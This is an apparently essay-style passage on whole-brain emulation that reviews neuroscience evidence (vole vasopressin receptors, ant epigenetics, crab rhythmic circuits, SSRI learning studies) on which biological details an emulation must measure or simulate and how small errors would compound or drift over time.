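The best-known evidence that a gene can alter attachment comes from voles. Prairie voles usually form lasting pairs, while meadow voles usually don't. Prairie voles also have far more of one receptor for the hormone vasopressin in the ventral pallidum, which is part of the reward system. Lim, Wang and colleagues used a virus to add the gene for this receptor to that region in male meadow voles (*Enhanced partner preference in a promiscuous species by manipulating the expression of a single gene*, 2004). After living with a female, the treated males preferred her to a stranger much more strongly than untreated males did.

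The virus gave adult cells more of a receptor and, as far as anyone knows, left their wiring mostly unchanged. This is close to the experiment critics of the wiring view would want. The treatment changed whom the animals sought out, a bigger change than making them more or less active.

Receptor levels also vary within a species. In *Sexual fidelity trade-offs promote regulatory variation in the prairie vole brain* (2015), Okhovat, Berrio and colleagues studied the same vasopressin receptor in prairie voles. Its levels in brain regions involved in spatial memory predicted how widely males ranged and how faithful they were. DNA variants near the receptor gene predicted how strongly the brain expressed that gene. An emulation built with typical prairie vole receptor levels might therefore make a roaming male more faithful than he was, although a team that had read his genome could correct some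 of the error.

A later experiment shows that a single gene can be a misleading guide to behavior. Drug studies had suggested that prairie voles need the receptor for another hormone, oxytocin, to form pairs. In *Oxytocin receptor is not required for social attachment in prairie voles*, Berendzen, Sharma and colleagues (2023) used gene editing to breed three lines of voles that lacked the receptor. Males and females still preferred their partners to strangers and raised their young.

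This doesn't overturn the earlier result, which involved a different receptor, but it does mean that a receptor can affect attachment in one experiment and be dispensable in another. One possible explanation is that the drugs also acted on other receptors. Another plausible one is that voles that never had the oxytocin receptor developed some other way to bond. An emulation would not have that chance, because its wiring would come from a brain that grew up with the receptor. If a builder left the receptor out, the copy would be more like an adult given a blocking drug than like one of the mutant voles.

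### Ants that change jobs

Researchers added or removed one gene in the vole experiments, but in carpenter ants they changed behaviour by altering how cells package the genes they already have. DNA winds around proteins called histones, and chemical tags on the histones loosen the packing and make nearby genes easier to use. In Florida carpenter ants, small workers called minors do most of the foraging, while large workers called majors seldom forage.

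In *Epigenetic (re)programming of caste-specific behavior in the ant Camponotus floridanus*, Simola, Graham and colleagues (2016) injected the brains of young majors with a drug that stops cells from removing these tags. The majors began to forage and kept doing so. Blocking one of the tag-removing enzymes more selectively had a similar effect, so the foraging was probably not just a side effect of the drug.

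In *Epigenetic Regulator CoREST Controls Social Behavior in Ants* (2020), Glastad, Graham and colleagues found that the treatment worked on five-day-old majors but not on ten-day-old ones. The treatment reduced the activity of genes for enzymes that break down juvenile hormone, which encourages foraging. So although it changed the packaging of many genes, it may have altered behaviour largely by raising the level of one hormone.

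The experiments show that a brief change in gene regulation can have a lasting effect on how an animal spends its time. They don't explain human careers, which don't depend on a chemical switch that closes in the first week of life. A scan made after the switch might still be able to leave out the genes if it recorded the hormone, the receptors and any new connections the switch had produced, but a scan made before it could not be used to predict the new behaviour without some model of the switch.

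### Receptor densities instead of running genes

The voles differed in how many receptors they had and where, and a level 5 emulation could store those numbers as fixed properties of each cell. The vole results therefore don't show that an emulation needs to model gene expression, which would require level 7 of the roadmap.

Living cells need their genes running all the time just to stay the same, because proteins wear out and the cell has to replace them. Suppose a neuron makes s receptors a day and loses a fraction k of its receptors each day. The number of receptors, R, then follows

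dR/dt = s − kR

and settles at s/k. If the neuron makes 100 a day and loses 10% a day, it has 1,000. Shutting down the gene would halve that in about a week. A computer has no such problem, since a stored value of 1,000 stays at 1,000. Much of what gene expression does in an adult brain may be maintenance of this kind, which an emulation gets free.

The shortcut fails when experience changes the rate of receptor production. If stress doubled it to 200 a day, a living neuron would move towards 2,000 receptors and get halfway there in about a week, while the emulated one would still have 1,000. The astrocytes that Dewa and colleagues studied changed the expression of their receptor genes within a day, so for some cells a fixed value would soon be out of date. A builder could probably handle this by adding a rule that moves R towards a target set by recent experience. This would require far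 less detail than a model of the whole genome, but researchers would have to find the rule for each important receptor.

Models of human brain activity offer some evidence that receptor densities are useful even when genes are left out. In *Whole-brain multimodal neuroimaging model using serotonin receptor maps explains non-linear functional effects of LSD*, Deco, Cruzat and colleagues (2018) used a map of the receptor that LSD mainly acts on to adjust how strongly each region responds to input. The model matched brain scans of people on LSD better with this map than with a shuffled one. But the map averaged receptor densities across other people and across whole regions, so the result is little evidence of how well receptor densities would capture one person's drives.

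Measuring receptors also provides information that a wiring map lacks. Sandberg and Bostrom describe "silent" synapses, which look normal under an electron microscope but don't respond to ordinary signals because they lack one type of glutamate receptor. They suggest labelling that receptor directly. Where possible, labelling receptors is better than estimating their numbers from messenger RNA, the working copies a cell makes of its active genes, because a cell can make a receptor without placing it on its surface.

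### The claim that RNA stores memory

All of this assumes that genes affect the person through receptors, hormones and synapses. A more radical claim is that RNA or chemical marks on DNA themselves store memories. If so, even a perfect map of every synapse and receptor would miss some of what a person has learned.

The main experiment involves *Aplysia*, a large sea slug. After electric shocks to its tail, it pulls in its siphon for longer when touched. In *RNA from Trained Aplysia Can Induce an Epigenetic Engram* (2018), Bédécarrats, Chen and colleagues extracted RNA from the nervous systems of shocked slugs and injected it into slugs that had never been shocked. Those slugs then held their siphons in for longer too, while RNA from unshocked slugs did not have this effect. A drug that blocks the addition of methyl groups to DNA prevented the change, which suggests that the RNA worked by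 altering DNA methylation. RNA from the shocked slugs also made sensory neurons in a dish more excitable.

The main doubt is whether the RNA carried anything specific from one slug to the other. Both the shocks and the RNA made the animals jumpy, but a hormone or an irritant could do that without containing a memory. A better test would be to train slugs to fear one signal and ignore another, then check whether slugs given their RNA made the same distinction. The experiment also used few animals, and it is hard to see how free RNA could reach the particular synapses involved in a detailed memory. Similar results reported in flatworms and rats in the 1960s attracted great interest, but other laboratories could not reliably reproduce them.

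David Glanzman, who led the sea slug work, also co-wrote the 2019 paper that found wide support for the role of synapses in memory. The two positions are compatible, since RNA and DNA marks could help maintain changes in synapses without storing a separate copy of the memory. The slug result is still relevant to temperament, because a general increase in jumpiness is closer to a change of character than to a remembered fact, and RNA from another animal was apparently enough to cause that increase.

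### Measured once or kept running

Based on current evidence, the table gives the most reasonable division between what a builder has to measure in the individual and what the emulation has to keep running.

| Detail | Measure in the individual? | Keep running? |
|---|---|---|
| Calcium signals in glia | No, they reset within minutes | Yes, as slow variables |
| How strongly glia respond to noradrenaline | Probably, at least by region | Only if the emulation has to adapt |
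| Number and location of receptors | Yes, wherever people differ | Can stay fixed for a short run; needs a rule for a long one |
| Gene expression | Useful as a clue to channels and receptors | Probably replaceable by rules for the proteins that matter |
| Chemical marks on DNA | Only if they hold information that proteins and synapses don't reveal | Probably not over days; unknown over years |

A builder might use typical glia for most purposes but has to simulate them, or the copy may keep going when it should stop. Gene expression poses nearly the opposite problem. Most of the effort goes into measuring its products in the particular brain being copied, and the emulation could then run for days or weeks without simulating any genes.

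This may not be enough over a lifetime. Puberty, pregnancy and chronic illness alter the expression of many genes together, and nobody has a short list of rules that reproduces their effects on what people want. An emulation of a 30-year-old with fixed receptors might be an excellent copy at first but still have a 30-year-old's drives after forty years of experience. Some people might choose that, but the original's drives would have changed with age.

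## Whether small errors in the copy cancel or add up

Even an emulation that includes every process it needs will have some values slightly wrong. The scan will mismeasure the size of some synapses, and a library of cell types will give some neurons a few too many receptors. A human brain has very roughly 100 trillion synapses, so the emulation could start out with trillions of small errors. Their effect on the person depends on their size and on whether they point in the same direction.

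### Chaos and the noise standard

In a chaotic system, tiny differences in the starting state grow until they are as large as they can get. Sandberg and Bostrom cite work showing that even three connected neurons can behave chaotically, and they think it very plausible that the brain does too. Suppose, for illustration, that the difference between a brain and its copy doubled every second. A difference of one part in a billion would reach full size in about 30 seconds, and a scan a thousand times more accurate would delay this by only 10 seconds, so no copy could predict exactly what the original person would have done.

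Sandberg and Bostrom reply that a copy need not predict exactly what the original brain would do. Synapses are unreliable and molecules move randomly, yet people still think coherently. A copy whose errors are smaller than this natural noise will do something the original brain might have done if its random events had gone slightly differently.

Rounding errors easily meet this standard. A computer that stores voltages across a 100-millivolt range as 16-bit numbers rounds them to steps of about 1.5 microvolts, while the background noise in recordings of brain tissue is tens of microvolts. An ordinary random number generator could probably supply the noise.

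People often argue online that personal identity must already survive this sort of divergence. If a woman looks up from her book a moment later than she would have, her brain activity takes a different course because it is chaotic, yet nobody thinks she has become someone else. Some people add that if a random fluctuation could have reversed a decision, that decision was never a deep part of her character. They see no reason to prefer the fluctuations in a living brain to equally random errors in a copy.

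This argument works well for errors in the brain's starting state, but it is less convincing for errors in lasting properties, such as how many receptors a cell has. In a weather model, a small error in today's temperatures changes which days it rains next month, but a small error in the sun's brightness changes the climate. Personality and motivation are more like the climate. Natural noise also varies from moment to moment, whereas an error in a receptor count stays the same.

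### Errors that point the same way

In *Faithful simulation*, a page for the website Arbital, Eliezer Yudkowsky argues that errors too small to notice individually can matter a great deal together. He imagines changing each simulated neuron by at most one phonon, the smallest unit of vibration in a solid. Each change would be lost in the neuron's thermal noise, but the total could be significant if all the changes pushed some larger property of the brain the same way. His other example is an emulation in which every synapse releases slightly more serotonin.

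Averaging over many synapses shrinks independent errors but not an error they all share. If N synapses have independent errors with a standard deviation of σ, the error in their average has a standard deviation of σ/√N. For 10,000 synapses and a standard deviation of 20%, that is 20%/100, or 0.2%. If every synapse instead releases 2% too much neurotransmitter, the average is 2% too high, however many synapses there are.

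| Number of synapses | Typical error in the average from independent 20% errors | Error in the average from a shared 2% bias |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 2% |
| 100 | 2% | 2% |
| 10,000 | 0.2% | 2% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.02% | 2% |

Errors that share even a small component do not fully cancel. If N errors each have standard deviation σ and any two have correlation ρ, the standard deviation of their average is σ × √(ρ + (1 − ρ)/N). For 10,000 synapses with 20% errors and a correlation of 0.01, this is about 2%, ten times as much as with independent errors.

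The noise standard therefore has to apply to totals and averages as well as to single components. A 2% bias is well below the noise of a synapse that varies by 20% from one signal to the next. But if 10,000 such synapses vary independently, their average varies by only 0.2%, so a 2% bias shared by all of them is ten times the noise in the average.

Ordinary changes in brain chemistry over a day may often move such an average by more than 2%, so a small bias would probably rarely be catastrophic. But the bias would be permanent, unlike those changes.

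Independent errors don't always cancel. Suppose the effect of a receptor grows with the square of its density. Independent errors of 20% would raise the average effect by 4%, because the cells with too many receptors gain more than the cells with too few lose. Adding more cells would not reduce this increase.

A particular memory may depend on a particular pattern of synapses, so random errors could degrade it even if they average to zero. Drives depend more on chemicals that reach many cells at once, so they are probably less vulnerable to random errors and more vulnerable to systematic ones, which shift many cells in the same direction.

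In discussing how an advanced AI could check an upload, Yudkowsky worries that a "tiny systematic skew" in the model of serotonin could turn someone into a psychopath. He gives no evidence that so small an error would do that, and patients taking antidepressants that act on serotonin seldom change so much. He would like the AI to test small pieces of brain, up to perhaps two columns of cortex, because test runs of whole brains might amount to creating people and killing them seconds later. But every piece could pass such a test while sharing an error that matters only in the whole brain.

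He also points out that someone has to choose which properties of the whole brain to preserve. One could regard the brain as a device for calculating whether its total number of synaptic signals is odd or even. Any copy would get that wrong almost immediately, but nobody would care. A builder who wants to preserve motivation has to identify the averages that affect it and check them directly.

### Errors from cell-type libraries

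Hayworth's plan to infer a neuron's properties from its type would give every neuron of a type the same errors. If the library gives a type of serotonin neuron 2% too many release sites, every neuron of that type in the emulation has 2% too many. Even a library that is accurate for the average person could be 2% too high for the person being emulated. A mistake in the rule for converting a synapse's size into its strength would likewise affect every synapse the rule is used on. Sandberg and Bostrom were unsure how much a scan of shapes alone could show about synaptic strength or the type of neuromodulator.

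A library of averages can also fail because an average neuron may behave unlike any of the neurons used to make it. *Individual Variability, Statistics, and the Resilience of Nervous Systems* (Marder, 2023) describes a computer study of 2,000 model neurons, 164 of which fired a single spike in each burst. A neuron built from the average channel values of those 164 fired three spikes per burst, because the firing pattern depended on the combination of values in each cell. Library builders could avoid this problem by storing complete sets of measurements from single cells.

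Shared errors are at least easier to correct, because there are far fewer of them. If a team noticed a 2% excess shared by 10,000 synapses, it could remove the excess by changing one number, whereas nobody could fix 10,000 unrelated mistakes one by one.

### Similar rhythms from different circuits

Biologists have studied how much a circuit's components can vary in the stomatogastric ganglion, a small cluster of neurons that moves the stomachs of crabs and lobsters. Three groups of its neurons fire repeatedly in a fixed order, a pattern called the pyloric rhythm.

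Prinz, Bucher and Marder (2004) simulated 20,250,000 versions of this circuit. Each version had three model neurons, each chosen from five or six candidates, and seven synapses, each with five or six possible strengths. The neurons fired in the right order in about 20% of the versions, and 452,516 versions (2.2% of the total) also matched recordings from 99 lobsters on all 15 features measured, such as the length of each burst.

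The successful circuits had very little else in common. All 150 combinations of model neurons appeared among them. Six of the seven synapses could take any strength from zero to the maximum, while the seventh nearly always had to be weak. Two circuits could produce almost the same rhythm even when every value the researchers compared differed at least threefold between them.

In *Models Wagging the Dog*, Nowotny and Rabinovich questioned whether a database of models is an adequate way to find out how nature builds circuits. Measurements from real animals do vary widely, though. Marder reports that any one property of the same identified neuron can differ two- to sixfold between animals.

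If a healthy circuit can have such varied components, a copy may not need every value to be right. But almost 98% of the combinations did not match the lobsters. Prinz and colleagues concluded that the rhythm depends on values that vary together, so that one compensates for another. Small, independent errors in each value could disrupt that compensation. *Training deep neural density estimators to identify mechanistic models of neural dynamics*, which analyses the same kind of circuit, also notes that neural systems can tolerate some changes but are highly sensitive to others.

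Fournier, Alonso and Marder (2025) came closer to testing a faulty copy in *Rhythmic circuit function is more robust to changes in synaptic than intrinsic conductances*. They took 100 model circuits with similar rhythms but different components, then multiplied the component values by independent random factors. Fewer circuits kept their rhythm as the errors grew. In all 100, errors in the neurons' own ion channels did more damage than errors in the synapses.

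This is awkward for the wiring view, on which we would measure the individual's synapses but take ion channels from a library. The comparison was uneven, because the researchers varied 27 channel values in each circuit but only seven synapses. But in two of the circuits they also varied just two values at a time. The rhythm survived in 49 to 61% of cases when they varied two channels, and in 62 to 94% when they varied two synapses. Fournier and colleagues caution that all these synapses are inhibitory and that the cortex may be different. Independent errors also have little chance to cancel in a circuit of three neurons, so a brain region with thousands of similar cells might tolerate errors better.

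### Hidden differences under stress

Crab neural circuits that look the same in normal conditions can fail in different ways under stress. In *Robustness of a Rhythmic Circuit to Short- and Long-Term Temperature Changes*, Tang, Taylor and colleagues (2012) removed the ganglion and its nerves from 32 crabs and warmed the tissue. Between 7 and 23 °C, the circuit's rhythm sped up about fourfold, but the neurons kept almost the same relative timing in every animal. Above 23 °C, the circuits began to differ. Some kept a good rhythm up to 31 °C, while others became irregular or stopped at different temperatures. The disrupted circuits recovered when the researchers cooled them.

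Acidity had a similar effect. Haley, Hampton and Marder (2018), in *Two central pattern generators from the crab, Cancer borealis, respond robustly*, found that the rhythm generally continued from pH 6.1 to 8.8. At pH 5.5, some circuits still worked and others fell silent. The circuit that drives the crab's heart differed in sensitivity from the stomach circuit, so a builder could not assume that one part of an emulation would withstand stress because another part had.

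The effect of one stress can also go unnoticed until a second is added. *Alterations in network robustness upon simultaneous temperature and pH perturbations* (Hampton, Kedia and Marder, 2024) reports that acid or alkaline conditions had little effect on the circuits' rhythm at ordinary temperatures but lowered the temperature at which it broke down. At 23 °C, all 15 circuits in normal saline kept a strong rhythm at least 95% of the time, but two of the eight in acid saline and two of the six in alkaline saline did not.

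*Mapping circuit dynamics during function and dysfunction* explains that a circuit has many more adjustable properties than its output has features, so many different circuits can produce the same normal activity. Presumably, a person's behavior on an ordinary day could hide errors in an emulation for the same reason. Testing the emulation after a sleepless night, and again after a missed meal, might not reveal an error that appears only when the two coincide.

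### Thresholds

Small errors are most dangerous near a threshold where the kind of activity changes. Rinberg, Taylor and Marder (2013), in *The Effects of Temperature on the Stability of a Neuronal Oscillator*, used a drug to isolate the neurons that set the pace of the crab's rhythm, then heated them. Of 14 preparations, three kept speeding up, four levelled off or slowed, and seven stopped. In some, the waves of voltage shrank gradually to nothing. Others switched abruptly from full-sized waves to silence, and one switched back and forth between the two at a constant temperature. In a simple computer model, small differences in the settings at 11 °C determined which kind of failure occurred, and versions that behaved almost identically at 11 °C behaved very differently when hot.

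A standard equation for the gradual kind of failure shows why the same error can be harmless or fatal. Let μ measure how strongly a circuit sustains its rhythm. The size of the waves, A, is then

A = √μ if μ is above zero, and A = 0 otherwise

An error that lowers μ from 0.50 to 0.48 shrinks the waves by about 2%, but an error of the same size that lowers μ from 0.01 to −0.01 stops them. The loops of excitation in the fly models also have a threshold, where each trip around the loop preserves exactly 100% of the activity.

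The clearest example in people is an epileptic seizure, in which large groups of neurons begin firing together. Hampton and colleagues note that a 4 °C rise in body temperature can cause convulsions and death in mammals. Marder speculates that people prone to seizures live closer to such a threshold than others, and that the same may be true of people with post-traumatic stress, who can seem well until something in their surroundings sets off their symptoms. If she is right, closeness to the threshold is a personal trait, and an emulation could match someone's everyday mood but still get this trait wrong.

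A shared error is more likely than scattered errors to push a large circuit over a threshold, because it moves every cell in the same direction. If all the inhibitory synapses in a region were 2% too weak, most people's circuits would probably still work normally, but a circuit already close to a seizure might have one.

### How neurons correct themselves

Living neurons can counteract some errors by adjusting themselves. Neurons taken from a crab's stomach circuit and kept in a dish fall silent at first, but after three days they respond to stimulation with normal-looking bursts. *Oscillatory network spontaneously recovers both activity and robustness* describes similar recovery in the whole circuit. Cutting off its neuromodulators disrupts the rhythm, but the rhythm later returns without them.

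Stolting and Beer (2026), in *When can neuronal activity-dependent homeostatic plasticity maintain circuit-level properties?*, explain the likely mechanism. A neuron uses the flow of calcium into the cell as a measure of its recent activity. If it has been too quiet, it changes its ion channels to become more excitable, and if it has been too active, it does the opposite. In a simplified form of their model, a neuron's excitability θ changes at a rate proportional to the gap between a target B and its average activity ō:

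dθ/dt ∝ B − ō

An emulation with this rule could remove many errors that its neurons share without anyone noticing them. If every neuron in a region started out slightly too excitable, each would become too active and then reduce its own excitability.

The rule has limits, because a neuron can sense how active it is but not whether the circuit is working correctly. Stolting and Beer built 100 model circuits that fired in the right order, disturbed them, and let two of the three neurons adjust. For 80 circuits, they found target activity levels that reliably restored the order. For 14, perfect recovery was impossible because some wrongly ordered circuits had the same average activity as correctly ordered ones. In one circuit, no target worked. Making one of its neurons more excitable lowered that neuron's average activity, so every correction made the error worse.

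An emulation that corrects its own errors may still not restore the same individual. Recovered crab circuits often have different channel values from the ones they started with, and those values affect how a circuit behaves under stress. Self-correction also depends on each neuron's target, which no scan can yet read from the neuron's structure. If targets differ between people and a builder takes them from a library, the emulation will steadily adjust itself towards the average person, even if the scan recorded the original settings correctly.

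### A drunk copy or a broken one

People in online discussions disagree about what a slightly faulty emulation would be like. Some expect it to resemble a person who is tired, feverish or drunk. They argue that small errors in a model of neurons amount to small changes in temperature or chemistry, which people have long experience with. An emulation as good as a slightly drunk person would still be impressive and even useful.

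Others reply that a drunk person's neurons still follow their normal rules. Alcohol acts through receptors and channels that the brain already has, whereas a software fault could change the basic way the brain processes information. The first group answers that in a model built from neurons, any fault would show up as neurons behaving differently, as they do on a drug.

Fever is a useful test of the comparison because it alters every process in the brain at once. Many biological processes speed up by a factor of 1.5 to 4 for each 10 °C of warming. A fever of 40 °C, three degrees above normal, would speed some of them up by about 13% and others by about 52%. Most people with such a fever are still recognisably themselves, which suggests a brain can tolerate quite large errors.

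However, brains have evolved to tolerate changes in temperature. Marder reports that when researchers choose the temperature sensitivities of a model neuron's channels at random, the neuron rarely keeps working as it warms up. Crabs cope because their channels have the right combination of sensitivities. Brains have not evolved to tolerate the errors of a particular piece of software, so a 13% error in a model could do more harm than a fever that changes the same process by 13%.

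Each side is probably right about some kinds of error.

| Error in the emulation | Nearest natural comparison |
|---|---|
| Small independent errors in many synapses | Ordinary noise, with some blurred memories |
| One type of receptor slightly too sensitive everywhere | A constant low dose of a drug |
| Many processes slightly too fast, in roughly the natural proportions | A mild fever |
| A shared error that pushes a circuit over a threshold | A seizure, or a circuit that falls silent |
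| A neuromodulator that excites cells it should inhibit | None |
| A missing process that normally ends a burst of activity | None, or a severe illness |

The drunk-person comparison fits the first three rows best, although a copy with such an error would never sober up.

The crab circuits can run normally for hours with differences that appear only in the heat. Similarly, an emulation could pass for the original person through months of ordinary life, then give up in a crisis that the original would have got through. The crab circuits are thus evidence against some people's view that either errors compound and the emulation becomes obviously inhuman within minutes, or feedback suppresses them and nobody can tell it from the original.

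## How wrong learning rules would change a person over time

An emulation could match its original perfectly on the first day and still go wrong later, because every conversation and disappointment alters some synapses. The model's rules for those changes are separate from its equations for how neurons fire, and a test on the first day would barely check them.

### From milliseconds to weeks

A brain's *fast dynamics* are how its neurons respond to input over milliseconds to seconds, given their present state. Its *learning rules* determine how experience changes its synapses and cells over minutes to years.

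| What changes | How long it takes | What it contributes |
|---|---|---|
| Voltages and spikes | Milliseconds to seconds | Seeing, speaking, reacting |
| Brief strengthening or weakening of a synapse after use | Hundreds of milliseconds to seconds | Keeping track of the last few moments |
| Lasting changes in synaptic strength | Minutes to hours | Remembering a conversation, or learning that a restaurant is bad |
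| Growth and loss of synapses | Days to weeks | Keeping skills and habits, and forming new ones |

Slower changes involve more complicated molecular machinery, which researchers know less about. Detailed images come only from dead tissue, so they show each synapse at a single moment. Researchers can measure neurons in a dish repeatedly, but a learning rule that fits the response to a standard laboratory stimulus may not hold in a brain during everyday activity.

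A more systematic approach would be to grow neurons of every type, stimulate them in different chemical conditions and examine them at set times afterwards. Nobody knows how many measurements this would take, but a million might cost about $100 million, and a hundred million might cost $5 billion to $10 billion.

### Emulations that cannot learn

A *frozen emulation* has fast dynamics but no learning rules. It might greet a friend by name and answer a question sensibly, because everything it needs is already in its synapses or its current activity. But nothing that happens to it has a lasting effect. It forgets the start of a conversation once its activity changes, so it may behave plausibly for only seconds or minutes. Someone could tell it every morning that its brother had died, and each time it would react as if it had never been told.

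Some patients with severe amnesia have part of the problem a frozen emulation would have. After brain surgery in 1953, Henry Molaison could form almost no new memories of events, but he could still hold a conversation, and with practice he got better at tracing a shape he could see only in a mirror. A frozen emulation would form no new memories and would not get better at the tracing.

Zanichelli and colleagues grade brain models by the timescale of the learning they reproduce, from none through seconds and days to years. Most existing models are at or near the bottom of that scale. Schons's *Building Brains on a Computer* describes a 2024 simulation with as many neurons as a human brain, which ran at 1/120th of normal speed and covered about five minutes of brain time. Five minutes is too short for most learning errors to show, even if the model had been accurate in every other way.

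A frozen emulation would at least not drift, and its operator could restart it from the same state for every task. This might suit someone who wanted to consult a fixed record of a person's opinions, but it would be useless for a project that takes a week.

### The case that learning rules are the weak point

Some sceptics of emulation argue that brains can tolerate a lot of damage to their fast dynamics but are easily disrupted by chemical changes to their learning rules. People who lose large amounts of brain tissue to injury or surgery can often still think and speak. By contrast, antidepressants alter how people process emotion, benzodiazepines (a class of sedatives) make it harder to form memories, and a night without sleep interferes with storing what someone learned the day before. A difference of one amino acid in COMT, an enzyme that breaks down dopamine, may affect a person's style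 of thinking.

Sceptics argue that a copy with slightly wrong learning rules would still be coherent. It would resemble someone on long-term medication, recognisably the same person but with altered learning, emotions and personality. They add that worse errors might push it into states no biological brain can reach, with unpredictable results.

The evidence that the brain's fast dynamics are more robust than its learning is weaker than it looks. Tissue loss is local, while a drug reaches cells throughout the brain and pushes many of them the same way, so the comparison is partly between two patterns of error. Patients also recover speech after a stroke partly by relearning it, which requires working learning rules. Benzodiazepines impair learning by strengthening fast inhibition between neurons, which is a chemical change in the fast dynamics. General anaesthetics also act largely on fast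 signalling, and can make someone unconscious in under a minute.

If one common gene variant has a noticeable effect, as in the COMT example, a builder would have to adjust the learning rules correctly for each person. This would be necessary even if, as the same sceptics expect, most differences between people lie in their wiring and builders could work out the rules once and reuse them with modest adjustments.

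### What a week of citalopram does to learning

A better test is to change someone's brain chemistry and measure how they learn. Michely, Eldar and colleagues (2022), in *Serotonin modulates asymmetric learning from reward and punishment in healthy human volunteers*, gave 66 people either 20 mg of citalopram (an SSRI) or a placebo daily for a week. On the first and last days, the volunteers played a card game. A computer drew a number from 1 to 9, and they could bet £5 that their card would be higher. They drew from three decks, one fair, one favourable and one unfavourable, and had to learn which was which from their wins and losses.

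By the last day, people on citalopram were learning less from wins and more from losses than people on placebo. The drug seemed to change how much a given win or loss altered their expectations, but not how heavily that win or loss weighed on their choices. An emulation with a wrong learning rule would behave in a similar way. The two groups won about the same amount of money, so a test that measured only performance would not have detected the change.

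The result is uncertain. Michely and colleagues found no clear effect after a single dose, but the difference between one dose and a week of doses was not significant, so the trial can't show that the effect takes time to build up. In *Beyond negative valence* (2017), Scholl, Kolling and colleagues gave volunteers the same drug for two weeks and found that they learned better about both rewards and effort.

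*Dopamine and serotonin differentially associated with reward and punishment processes in humans* (Mkrtchian, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) pooled 107 placebo-controlled studies of healthy people. Drugs that raise dopamine increased learning from rewards, or sensitivity to them, by 0.26 standard deviations. Drugs that raise serotonin increased learning from punishments, or sensitivity to them, by 0.32 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.05 to 0.59). These measures mix how quickly people learn with how much they care about the outcome, and few of the studies separated the two. Brain chemistry probably does affect learning, but typical drug doses seem to shift it modestly.

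### States no living brain reaches

The worry about impossible states has some theoretical support. In *Hebbian learning*, the connection between two neurons strengthens when they are active together. *Biological detail and graph structure in network neuroscience* (2025) explains that this rule alone would cause runaway excitation, because stronger connections cause more joint activity, which strengthens the connections again. Living neurons prevent this partly by adjusting their own excitability.

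The speed of the correction matters too. *Multi-Scale Temporal Homeostasis Enables Efficient and Robust Neural Networks* (2026) describes an argument by Zenke, Gerstner and Ganguli that the traditional stabilising processes, which take hours to days, are too slow to restrain learning that acts within seconds. Suppose a connection grew by 1% every second. After ten minutes it would be nearly 400 times as strong, before a process that takes hours could do much about it. If this argument is right, brains must also have faster safeguards, and an emulation that included only the slow ones would be unstable.

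An emulation that failed this way would probably have something like a seizure, and its operators would notice at once. If the software limits how strong a synapse can get, the failure could be less obvious. The synapses in a circuit could get stuck at that limit, and the person might keep returning to the same worry whatever happened to them.

### A bias that stays small

A simple model shows why some learning errors do little harm however long the emulation runs. Suppose someone takes up an activity that turns out well with probability p. A good occasion is worth 1 and a bad one 0. The person keeps an estimate Q of what the activity is worth and updates it each time:

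- after a good occasion, Q rises by a × (1 − Q)
- after a bad occasion, Q falls by b × Q

Here a is the learning rate for good surprises and b the rate for bad ones. *Three heads are better than two* uses a rule of the same kind to model how people make choices. The estimate keeps moving, but it settles around the level where the average rise equals the average fall:

p × a × (1 − Q) = (1 − p) × b × Q, so Q = ap / (ap + b(1 − p))

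If a and b are equal, Q = p, which is correct. If p is 0.5 and a is 10% larger than b, Q settles at 1.1/2.1, or about 0.52. The copy slightly overrates the activity, and its error will still be about that small after ten thousand more occasions, because each new experience also corrects the estimate.

The bias also leaves many preferences unchanged. It raises the estimates of all activities that can succeed or fail without changing their order, so an activity that succeeds 60% of the time still beats one that succeeds 50% of the time. However, it can reverse a close choice between a gamble and a sure thing. Someone with equal learning rates would prefer a guaranteed 0.51 to an activity worth 0.50 on average, but the copy would choose the activity.

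Learning at different rates from good and bad outcomes is not necessarily a fault. *Three heads are better than two* cites a proof by Cazé and van der Meer that unequal rates can sometimes help a learner tell good options from bad ones. *Dissociation between asymmetric value updating and perseverance in human reinforcement learning* describes evidence that people often learn more from good outcomes, which leads them to repeat their choices. A faithful emulation would need the same bias as the original person, so making the two rates equal might introduce an error.

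### When choices decide what is experienced

The correction works only if the person keeps doing the activity. Suppose a woman joins a choir whose rehearsals go well half the time, and an evening at home is reliably worth 0.2 to her. She initially estimates a rehearsal's value at 0.5 and keeps going unless her estimate falls below 0.2. Her learning rates are both 0.22. Her copy has the same rate for good surprises (a) but a rate of 0.20 for bad ones (b), so a is again 10% larger than b.

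If the first four rehearsals go badly, her estimate falls to 0.5 × 0.78⁴, or 0.185, and she leaves. The copy's estimate falls to 0.5 × 0.80⁴, or 0.205, and it goes back for a fifth. Although the estimates differ by only 0.02, the copy may sing in the choir for years, while the woman will never learn that those four rehearsals were unusually bad.

Eight rehearsals can produce 256 equally likely sequences of good and bad outcomes. The woman leaves by the eighth rehearsal in 33 of them (13%), and the copy leaves in 20 (8%). The exact numbers depend on the values chosen for the example, but the difference would recur across jobs, hobbies and friendships. If each of them started 200 of these, the copy would keep up about ten that the original would have dropped by the eighth occasion. Since the copy is always the one that stays longer, people who knew them both might eventually call it more persistent.

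Denrell and March (2001), in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, describe the hot stove effect, in which people avoid whatever first looked bad and so never discover that it was better than it seemed. *Conformist social learning leads to self-organised prevention against adverse bias* shows how the effect arises in a model where the learner chooses an option more often the higher it estimates the option's value, and the estimate doesn't change unless the option is chosen. Such a learner can end up avoiding risky options that would have brought high rewards. The strength of the effect depends partly on how often the learner tries options that look worse.

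In real life, a friend in the choir might also persuade the woman to come back, and one good evening would raise her estimate from 0.185 to about 0.36. Lock-in is therefore most likely where nobody invites a person to try again, or where trying again is difficult, as it can be with a career or a marriage.

The citalopram game had part of this structure, because volunteers who declined a bet did not see how it would have turned out. But Michely and colleagues had the computer adjust its numbers so that everyone kept betting about half the time. This made learning easier to measure but also prevented anyone from giving up gambling altogether. A week of the same drug in ordinary life might change people's behavior more than the game could show.

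### How much people change anyway

Drift is a departure from how the original person would have developed, and people develop a good deal. *Sixteen Going on Sixty-Six* (Damian, Spengler and colleagues, 2019) compared the personality scores of 1,795 Americans in high school with their scores 50 years later. On average, traits changed by half a standard deviation, mostly towards greater maturity. Depending on the trait, between 20% and 60% of people changed by more than measurement error could explain. The correlation between people's rankings at the two times was only 0.31, even after correction for measurement error. An emulation with exactly the same personality scores at 66 as at 16 would therefore be unusual.

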